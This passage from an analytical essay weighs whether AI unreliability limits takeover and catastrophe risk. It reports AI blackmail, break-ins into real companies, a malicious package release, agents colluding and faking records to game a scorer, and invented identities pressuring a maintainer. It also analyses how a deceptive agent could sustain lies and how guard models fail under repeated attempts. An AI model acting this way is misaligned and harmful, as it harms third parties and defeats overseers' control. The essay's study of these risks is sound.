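The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote and how quickly. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

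The findings on accuracy agree with those from 2025. Across groups and models, the total number of factual claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but listeners were bad at noticing the difference. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

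In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results show that a speaker can mix false claims with true ones without becoming much less persuasive, but not that a speaker whose claims were mostly false would do as well. The models had learned a great deal about British politics, and even their false claims had to be plausible. The listeners rewarded plausibility, which models already learn from next-word prediction, and a model can make many plausible claims without being able to tell which of them are true. The listeners were also paid volunteers who had little at stake and little reason to check the claims.

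The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither group had a detectable effect on a new donation. To change someone's opinion for good, a persuader will probably have to keep talking to them, which gives the listener more chances to notice that something is wrong.

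### What a lasting lie requires

None of these experiments tested a deception that has to last for months among people who check what they are told, so how much accuracy that requires is a matter of argument. An example makes the difference fairly clear.

Suppose an AI agent raises money by telling strangers that a sponsor will double any gift made today. It doesn't know whether there is a sponsor. Another agent runs a company's computer systems and has secretly rented a server for its own use, at £4,000 a month. It tells anyone who asks that the payments are for backups.

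| | The sponsor | The secret server |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener knows | Usually nothing about the charity's sponsors | Different things for the accountant, the IT manager and the auditor, and they talk to each other |
| What would expose the lie | A phone call that few donors will make | The contract, the invoices, the supplier, or a request to restore a file |
| What the agent has said before | Nothing | Every earlier answer to everyone |
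| Cost of one mistake | One donation | Probably the server, and perhaps the agent |

The first agent is bullshitting and can get away with it, but the second has to be a liar in Frankfurt's full sense. It must know that the server has no backups, or it won't realise that a request for an old file is dangerous. It must also know who might make that request and what they have already heard. If it wrongly believes that the accountant never sees the contracts, it will guard the wrong evidence, much as Sartre's prisoner named the wrong hiding place.

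Repeated questions make this harder. Suppose people ask the second agent 100 questions over six months, and some share of its answers conflict with the evidence or with something it said earlier. If the answers are independent and one noticed conflict is enough to expose the lie, the chance that the story survives is:

| Share of answers that conflict | If people notice every conflict | If people notice one in ten |
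|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 90% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 61% |
| 20% | Practically zero | 13% |

An agent with a 20% error rate would get through a single question four times out of five, even against a perfect checker. Over 100 questions it has no real chance against careful people, though it might survive careless ones. The accuracy a deceiver needs therefore depends a good deal on how careful its victims are. People sometimes accept a clumsy excuse for a contradiction, but someone who has caught one tends to look for more, so the chances of being caught on different questions aren't independent.

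An agent could avoid many contradictions with its own earlier statements by keeping a complete log of what it has told everyone, which no human liar can do, and searching it before answering. But the log would not include what other people told each other, such as what an accountant heard from a supplier, and models have had mixed results in tests of tracking other people's beliefs. Someone could also find the log and use it as evidence of the deception.

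Hallucination is a particular handicap when a lie has to hold up over time. A careful liar says as little as possible and promises to look into anything he doesn't know. A model that fills gaps with invented details might name a backup engineer who doesn't exist, and the IT manager could discover the lie by asking to speak to that engineer. A fundraiser can get away with such details because the donor will be gone in ten minutes.

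### Which kinds of influence survive

A speaker loses little by ignoring the truth when the influence has to work only once. A person who has sent money or given away a password may discover the falsehood an hour later, when it is too late, so it doesn't matter that persuasion fades within months. Ignoring the truth also does little harm when a speaker approaches many people and can succeed despite failing with most of them, as in fraud or political messaging, unless the people who aren't persuaded warn the others.

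Inaccurate claims can influence people for years if nobody can check them or nobody wants to. Shoko Asahara's followers could not test his prophecy of an apocalyptic war until the date arrived. When a chatbot flatters people by calling them insightful, few look for evidence that it is wrong. A speaker who sticks to such claims can keep the same audience for a long time, but he gets only what that audience is able and willing to give.

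Deceiving competent people is different, because they can check an agent's claims against evidence it doesn't control. This applies when an agent hides its activities from a security team, pretends to be a particular employee or builds a coalition on promises. In these cases the sceptics' second premise looks about right, although the accuracy the agent needs is about the lie and the people who might uncover it.

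A plan for taking power might use both kinds of influence. An agent could talk an employee into handing over a password in ten minutes with claims it had never checked. It might then need to lie for months, keeping track of what was true, to hide how it used the password.

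## Harm done by models that misread their situation

An agent that lies for months needs accurate beliefs about the people it is lying to, and it could be wrong even about whether they exist. Developers test models in made-up companies and on mock computer networks, so a model often has to work out from the text it is given whether its surroundings are real. In 2026 some models broke into the systems of real organisations because they mistook them for simulations, while others did so even though they had correctly concluded that the systems were real.

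### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several developers. In the best-known one, the model played Alex, an AI system that read a company's email and could send messages without approval. Its instructions were to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and was about to replace it with a system that had the opposite goal.

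Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. The researchers had written the emails to make blackmail look like the only option left. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and nobody could reach the chief executive or the rest of the board. The rates therefore show what models did when they seemed to have no alternative, which may be very different from what they would do in ordinary office work. When the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict over goals, no model misbehaved.

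In another version, the researchers told Claude to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. It misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. Kyle and his company were fictional, so Claude behaved worse in the runs where its stated view was false.

This doesn't establish that the false view caused the blackmail. Claude formed its own view in each run instead of being assigned one at random, and whatever led it to take the emails seriously in a particular run might also have led it to blackmail Kyle. A model's written reasoning also may not match the information that steers its actions. A model could write "this is probably a test" because it has spotted the signs of one, or because such remarks are common in the text it learned from. A better experiment would randomly vary the clues that the situation is a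 test and check whether the model's behaviour changed with them.

If the stated views do reflect something that steers the model, safety tests will make it look better behaved than it is, because it behaves best when it recognises a test. In the incidents of 2026, however, models did real damage partly because they thought they were in a test. These findings are compatible because the effect of recognising a test depends on what the model thinks the test is for. The same model can have a reason to be honest when it thinks its honesty is being tested and a reason to hack when it thinks it is in a hacking exercise.

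### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which a Claude model broke into the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic found them in July 2026 by searching the records of 141,006 runs. All six were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer on a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

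The models' mistake therefore began with the people running the test, who were also wrong about the internet connection. In Nozick's terms, a model that trusted the prompt's statement that there was no internet access had an insensitive belief, because the prompt would have included that statement whether or not it was true. But the three models also found evidence against the prompt, and they responded to it differently.

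Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. In four runs it found the real company online, attacked it, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious harm of the three incidents. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic's general analysis gives this explanation for every run in which a model knowingly continued, but its account of this incident reports such reasoning in only those two.

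Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if this was the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. A model's training text ends before people use the model, so the correct date can look like a mistake. When real security scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted characters.

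An unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the compromised machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic says it saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and the record mostly fits that. Mythos 5 did try to get money, which is a form of power in Carlsmith's sense, but only to pay for a phone number it needed to open an email account. It found an email provider that didn't require one and went back to looking for the flag.

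Anthropic also considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers want). The company stands to benefit from that conclusion, and in July it was still arranging for METR to review the transcripts. It concedes that Mythos 5 went to unacceptable lengths regardless of what it believed. It is also cautious about drawing conclusions from only the newest model having stopped, since three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison.

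### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face happened earlier the same month. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. The article cited a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent had been exploring what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

A much more detailed investigation, published four weeks later, points the other way. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI, with access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. In the sample checked for this,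 the investigators found no agent that had concluded it was an intended part of the task. One agent's reasoning ran: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents had a different false belief, about how OpenAI would mark their work. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. Some of the tasks appear impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

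Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days on ways to fool the scorer they imagined. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how that scorer worked.

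Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Motive expressed in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more. But if the labels are roughly right, the mistake about the scorer probably contributed to the attack, since agents that knew how the marking worked would have had much less to look for. They would still have cheated, and more efficiently. They might also have broken into something else, because agents taking the same test had seized administrator rights over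 one of OpenAI's internal systems in June.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process data for Hugging Face's users, obtained login details for its live systems and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

This case is the closest to power-seeking. The agents collected login details and computing resources that would have been useful for many purposes, and some wrote about making the "collective" more capable in general. But the collective's main purpose was to pass the test. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that the others could learn about the scorer. That would be odd for a system that wanted power for itself, but less odd for one that wanted power for the group.

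LeCun's claim that these agents did exactly what they had been asked to do is hard to reconcile with this record. Their instructions were to use only the specified weakness, with a warning that they would fail if they used anything else. His claim about the sandboxes is better supported, since they did fail.

### The UK institute's tests

Days after OpenAI announced what its agents had done, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. AISI deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. The incident ran from 25 to 28 July and involved 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to a passage of AISI's technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

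In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of these actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. These efforts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute nevertheless said the activity was more severe than it had anticipated and showed signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours".

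These agents may not have thought they were in a simulation, because the conditions were different from Anthropic's. The institute had connected them to the internet on purpose. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that the institute listed five factors that may have contributed, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. An agent might therefore have known that the maintainer was a real person and not considered him off limits. It might also have taken him for a scripted character, as Mythos 5 did with the security scanners, or never considered whether he was real.

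The fake identities don't show whether the agents thought their targets were real. Deceiving a target requires thinking about what will persuade them, whether they are a real maintainer or a character in a game. The institute's phrase "what were, in practice, real people and organisations" describes who the targets were, not who the agents took them to be.

### Accurate about software, wrong about the context

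In the Anthropic and Hugging Face cases, the models were good enough at hacking to get into real systems but badly misunderstood their situation. Anthropic says its models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown weaknesses, but misunderstood how OpenAI would score their test.

One likely reason for the combination is that running software can expose an agent's technical errors, but nothing shows it as clearly whether a company is fictional. OpenAI's agents faced a similar problem with the scorer, which ran only after an agent had submitted its answer, when the agent's run normally ended. Some agents arranged to send information back to the others after submitting, and one revealed part of the command that started the scorer. They correctly suspected that they knew too little about the scoring, but they never found out that their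 main assumption was false.

This counts against premise 2 in its general form. The model couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation and took the correct date as evidence that it was, so it plainly lacked a reliable general ability to tell true from false. It still got into a security company's systems. Getting in required it to be right about the software it was attacking, and it mostly was.

An error about the context can also remove a reason for restraint. Suppose a model assigns a value of 1 to capturing a flag and −100 to attacking a real company, because of the harm. It should attack only if it puts the chance that the company is real below about 1%. A model that is wrongly certain it is in a simulation will attack even though it gives harm great weight, and will do as much damage as a model that gives harm none.

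The same calculation makes Mythos 5's reasoning look worse. It had already concluded that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, so it needed to be almost certain that the internet was fake before going ahead. An unexpected date and some unfamiliar security certificates couldn't justify that much confidence. Mythos 5 was poorly calibrated as well as mistaken, since a model only 90% sure it was in a simulation would have had good reason to stop.

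The Hugging Face case fits this pattern only in part. The agents' false belief about the scorer gave them a reason to attack, by making them think they needed information they could have done without, but it didn't make the attack seem harmless.

### Whether the models knew enough to stop

On a less charitable reading, false beliefs explain rather little, because the models knew enough to stop and carried on regardless. A model that cares about real harm and one that cares only about the flag behave identically for as long as they think the target is simulated:

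| | Thinks the target is simulated | Thinks the target is real |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to avoid real harm | Attacks | Stops |
| Wants only the flag | Attacks | Attacks |

We can distinguish the two only by what a model does once it thinks the target is real. Anthropic's research model stopped, although later than Anthropic would have liked. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. In two of the runs it assumed that the company must be part of the exercise, which partly excuses it, but the appearance of a real company's name in a puzzle doesn't normally mean that the company has agreed to be attacked.

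Mythos 5 is harder to classify because it reasoned its way out of the conclusion that would have made it stop. This could have been an honest mistake or something like motivated reasoning, in which a model trained to capture flags tends to settle on whatever view of the situation lets it continue. If it was motivated reasoning, the goal partly caused the false belief, and better evidence might not help much. One run isn't enough to tell which it was. Researchers could test for motivated reasoning by giving a model the same ambiguous clues in tasks where stopping would set back its goal a lot and in tasks where stopping wouldn't set it back at all, then comparing its conclusions.

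The less charitable reading clearly fits the Hugging Face case better. A few agents held back. One refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and none of the agents in their transcripts tried to alert a human.

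This evidence also comes from written reasoning, but it is somewhat stronger than such evidence usually is. The agents openly planned to fake their own records, apparently assuming that the scorer would not read their reasoning, so they had little motive to disguise it. The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They worried that it made the agents look better than they were, because it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Such a bias would tend to hide signs that the agents knew they were doing wrong, but the investigators still found plenty of them.

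OpenAI's explanation has more to do with training than with false beliefs. The company blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents. It had sometimes accidentally rewarded similar behaviour in training. For example, an agent meant to recreate a hidden piece of software copied the original instead and got full credit. OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A model's tendency to break the rules can evidently change a great deal while its ability to tell true from false stays the same.

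### Why none of this was a takeover

None of these agents came close to gaining lasting control. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model that had led the attack. Anthropic ended its tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. The agents were trying to pass tests, and none of their known plans required keeping control of anything after the test ended.

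People were slow to notice, however. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected the break-ins. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June about agents taking the same test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The company did not identify the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after it ended. In the meantime, agents had compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

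These cases also don't show how far the agents would have gone. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. The attack slowed before Hugging Face shut the agents out, because many of them, including the main organisers, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. One of the remaining agents found that a service it had been using no longer worked, guessed that too many agents were using it, and decided to wait until it recovered.

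## Which catastrophic scenarios need an accurate model

The agents that broke into real companies in 2026 did damage without any plan to keep control. A takeover is only one way AI could contribute to a catastrophe, so the sceptics' argument that language models cannot take over does not rule out the others. Some sceptics claim more than that argument supports. TechTalks, for example, argued that a language model could not cause an extinction-level event because it gets so much wrong.

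Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They split the probability of reaching any of these, *P(E)*, into two parts:

*P(E) = P(C) · (1 − Q) + P(E without C)*

Here *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if *C* happens. The last term covers futures in which people lose their influence without any such catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, but if, for example, *P(C)* is 10%, *Q* is 95% and the last term is 2%, the total is 10% × 5% + 2%, or 2.5%. Proof that models are too unreliable to seize power would lower *P(C)* only somewhat, because misuse and accidents also contribute to it, and might not change the last term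 at all.

In their analysis, strategic competence matters most in scenarios where a system has to keep its influence for a long time or get round people who try to stop it. It matters much less in others: "An error with large consequences need not involve planning against human opposition." They also support the sceptics on one point, which is that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people scattered across the world would all fail to survive and rebuild. An intelligent opponent that keeps interfering with the recovery would be one explanation, but an accident involves no such opponent. So an unreliable system could cause a disaster more easily than it could make the disaster permanent.

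### Takeover by a misaligned agent

Premise 1 fits this scenario best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. It lists three conditions for this: the systems must be capable enough to undermine control, they must tend to use their capabilities to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity.

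The review lists seven relevant capabilities, and two of them are kinds of accuracy. *Theory of mind* is the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs and motives. *Situational awareness* is a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Planning and evading oversight also depend on accurate information, while persuasion needs much less of it, at least in a single conversation.

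According to the review, current systems show early signs of these capabilities but fall well short of what loss of control would require. A system would have to combine several of them over long periods in the real world. The review came out in February, before the summer's break-ins, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports its conclusion alongside those incidents. The incidents don't contradict the review's conclusion, because none of the agents kept the access it gained.

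Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined the quality of 19 studies of eight relevant properties. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws. The label isn't a probability estimate. Situational awareness was the only property they judged "weakly implausible", because the most rigorous study found evidence against it and the others could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text.

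The Safety Report, by contrast, found that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Both findings could be right, since a model might recognise a typical test without understanding much else about its situation. Uuk and colleagues covered only models available up to mid-2025, and their verdict on situational awareness depended most on the scoring method. Stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible". The evidence is therefore especially unsettled on situational awareness, which is one of the kinds of accuracy a takeover would need most.

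Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a misaligned system would get the opportunity to cause a catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations give a system consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. In their view, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They regard deception by models as an engineering problem, and note that developers can look inside a model for signs of it.

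This is a good argument about systems that wait for people to give them access, but OpenAI's agents took their access to Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had decided whether to trust them.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through research. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to putting such risks in a separate category and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example seems to support this objection, because astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by studying the asteroid more closely.

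### Misuse by people

A person who uses AI to cause harm can supply the goal, the plan and the understanding of the world. The model then needs to be right only about its own part of the work, and even there the person may catch its mistakes.

A model's ignorance can even make misuse easier. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who asks a model to write a persuasive email to a company employee. The request looks the same whether the email is for marketing or for stealing a password, and only the attacker's software contains the information that distinguishes them. They conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training.

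A model's unreliability gives less protection against misuse by experts than by novices. Suppose a model writes instructions for a 20-step technical project and gets each step right 90% of the time. A novice who follows them exactly has a 12% chance of getting through all 20. An expert who spots and corrects nine in ten of the errors has an 82% chance, because the expert can tell true from false in ways the model and the novice cannot. GTG-1002, the group that used Claude for spying, had people who could check whether the model's findings were real.

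More accurate models would therefore help novices most in projects where a mistake would ruin the plan and be hard to notice. This matters especially for biological weapons, which *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Accuracy matters less for fraud, because a fraudster can succeed even if most attempts fail.

If a dictator used AI to seize a country permanently, humanity might lose most of its influence without any AI system having taken over. Seizing the country would require strategic competence, but that could come from the dictator rather than the AI.

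### Accidents in systems that people rely on

Gary Marcus thinks language models are unreliable and finds that alarming. In 2023 he coined the term "MAI risk" for the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used (Marcus, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*). He wrote that people of ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history, and that the most important factor is how much power they have, which often depends on access. His example was a single idiot with the nuclear codes, who could in principle destroy the world.

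Marcus more or less accepts premise 3 but draws the opposite lesson from it. His argument requires people to connect the model to something important and then fail to notice when it is wrong, but it doesn't require the model to have goals.

A computer came close to causing such an accident long before language models existed. Early on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm.

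Petrov was right that the alarm was false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches. He couldn't have known that, but he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar showed nothing, and he didn't trust the new satellite system. He later said he had been far from certain.

Invented figures show why Petrov's doubts were reasonable. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000 and the system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if it never misses an attack, only about 1% of its alarms are real. Suppose also that every false alarm shows only a few missiles, but only one real attack in 100 does. The chance that Petrov's alarm was real then falls to about 0.01%. The system's confidence rating was very weak evidence of an attack, because sunlight could produce the same rating as a missile.

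Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have found the mistake themselves. But the case shows that to prevent this kind of accident, somebody has to track whether the machine is right on that occasion. Petrov could do that only because he had information from other sources and a reason to doubt the machine.

A machine's obvious unreliability can protect people by keeping them alert. Suppose an AI system makes the wrong decision 10% of the time and its operators, who know this, catch 99% of the errors. Errors slip through in one decision in 1,000. The developers then cut the error rate to 1%. The operators now rarely see a mistake, so they pay less attention and catch only half of them. Errors now slip through in five decisions in 1,000.

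Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations first test systems on minor decisions also applies here. It probably holds for aircraft and nuclear plants, where regulators insist on such testing. It holds less well for lawyers, who have filed AI-written briefs in hundreds of cases without checking the citations.

Marcus has continued to consider AI both flawed and dangerous as models have improved. In 2025 he still thought generative AI was too flawed to transform the world, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). After the Hugging Face break-in, he said that AI systems were getting more powerful, partly because developers had added loops that let the systems retry until they succeed. He also said they were "fundamentally not actually that smart" and could not properly understand an instruction not to steal login details (Brangham and Norris,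 in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*). He thought the danger grew with the number of agents, and blamed OpenAI for failing to monitor them. He wants binding standards, with criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm.

### Gradual loss of human influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people reasonably content. If AI systems can do most of this work, that reason weakens. The changes could also reinforce one another. For example, companies that depend on AI could use their wealth to secure laws that make it harder for people to limit its use.

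No system in this scenario has to want power or understand what would happen if it had it. A model that processes insurance claims only has to be good enough for an insurer to choose it over a clerk. The insurer tracks its own costs, and the scenario can happen without anyone tracking human influence as a whole.

An AI system can be good enough to replace a worker and still be fairly bad. Suppose a clerk costs an insurer £40,000 a year and makes mistakes that cost it another £2,000. An AI system costs £3,000 a year and makes ten times as many mistakes, which cost £20,000. The insurer saves £19,000 a year by replacing the clerk, and would save even more if its customers paid for the mistakes. *Slopworld 2035*, a fictional scenario, describes a similar future, in which companies adopt AI despite its unreliability and people end up living in badly designed buildings.

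Unreliability slows this process wherever mistakes cost an employer more than wages do, but doesn't stop it. Unreliability could also make the result worse, since people would have handed their influence to systems that do the job badly.

This is a problem for premise 1. If a takeover means AI systems gaining control that humans cannot take back, gradual disempowerment could end in a takeover without any AI system having strategic competence. A sceptic could reply that a takeover has to involve an active attempt to seize control. That definition answers this objection to premise 1, but the argument then doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, through which humanity could still permanently lose control.

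The loss would not necessarily be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people delegate decisions all the time and can still change their minds. Delegation becomes an existential problem only if people also lose every realistic way of reversing it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect serious harm from people and companies using AI for their own ends, including more inequality and more concentrated power, but think this harm is unlikely to be existential. An unreliable system makes reversal more likely in one respect, because people who can see that it works badly have a reason to want the old arrangement back.

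### Systems that spread without a plan

A virus has no beliefs, but it can still spread around the world, and so can a computer program. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a small program that copied itself from one computer to another. The program had no model of the internet. It was supposed to check whether a machine already had a copy, but because defenders might fake the answer, Morris made it install itself one time in seven regardless. His own model of the internet was wrong, and this rate was far too high. Copies piled up and slowed thousands of computers until they were almost unusable.

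An AI system that copied itself would not need a high success rate either. It spreads if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. Suppose each copy makes 30 attempts and 95% of them fail. It leaves 1.5 new copies on average, so after 20 generations one copy has become more than 3,000. If 98% of the attempts fail, it leaves an average of 0.6, and the copies soon die out. A small improvement in reliability can therefore matter a lot when each copy leaves about one new copy, but hardly at all when it leaves far fewer.

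Selection can partly replace truth-tracking in this scenario. If copies differ, for instance because they carry different instructions or stored notes, the ones that happen to suit the available computers will become more common, even if no copy has an accurate model of why it succeeded. But selection favours whatever worked in the past, so a new security measure could stop every variant at once. A system that could predict how defenders would respond would be much harder to get rid of.

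Today's models are probably still below the threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they cannot reliably complete some key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers, although in at least one laboratory study a model copied what it had been told were its own files to a new server. Uuk and colleagues found only two suitable studies of autonomous replication, and their results conflicted. Even a model that spread successfully might be only an expensive nuisance, as Morris's program was, unless it reached essential systems.

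| Scenario | What someone or something has to track | What can track it | Effect of an unreliable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a misaligned agent | How people will respond, and what would stop them regaining control | The model | Makes success less likely, but may lead to more attempts |
| Misuse | Which steps work and which have failed | The user, with the model's help | Hinders novices more than experts, and hardly hinders mass fraud |
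| Accident | Whether the machine is right this time | An operator or an independent system | Raises the risk, especially if errors are rare enough for people to stop checking |
| Gradual loss of influence | Which tasks AI can do more cheaply | Companies and governments | Slows the process where employers pay for the errors |
| Spread without a plan | Where and how copies can be made | Selection | Slows the spread, and stops it if each copy leaves fewer than one successor |

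### An accurate model without goals

If some dangers don't require an accurate AI system, an accurate system might also not be dangerous. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues hope to build such a system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it but not act in it. One part would develop theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to estimate the probability of possible answers, with enough uncertainty built in to avoid overconfidence.

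They suggest using it to speed up science, to check the actions that AI agents propose, and to help researchers build more advanced AI safely. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is compatible with this plan, since it shows that competent agents must contain a world model but leaves open whether a system can contain one without being an agent.

A purely predictive system could still acquire something like a goal. Suppose it predicts that a bank will fail, customers read the prediction and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A system that developers reward for accurate predictions might learn to make predictions that come true because people believe them. To guard against this, Bengio and colleagues propose using a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world and limiting the system to *counterfactual* questions, such as what would happen to the bank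 if nobody ever saw the answer.

These safeguards don't prevent other people from building an agent around the system. A short program could list possible actions, query the system for the probability that each would achieve a goal, carry out the most promising one and repeat. The Scientist AI would still have no goals, but the combination would be an agent with a very good world model, which LeCun says current agents lack. The Scientist AI's developers could restrict access to prevent this, but a competitor who copied the design might not. Companies would have a strong commercial reason to build the agent, since many customers want work done as well as questions answered.

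A model used as a guard can also fail when an agent makes repeated attempts. Suppose the guard wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, and an agent tries 1,000 different versions. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Developers could greatly reduce that chance by stopping the agent after a few refusals. But a very low error rate on ordinary requests doesn't show that the guard would reliably stop an agent searching for its mistakes.

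### Whether more accurate models are more dangerous

Unreliability gives people some protection in several of these scenarios, which raises the question of whether developers should try to remove it. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, argues more generally that safety work can be harmful. In its analogy, a rock climber who is certain to fall is four feet up when she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety device, but it would only let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder not to give it to her.

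Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure will certainly happen. (They suggest counting events that directly kill at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
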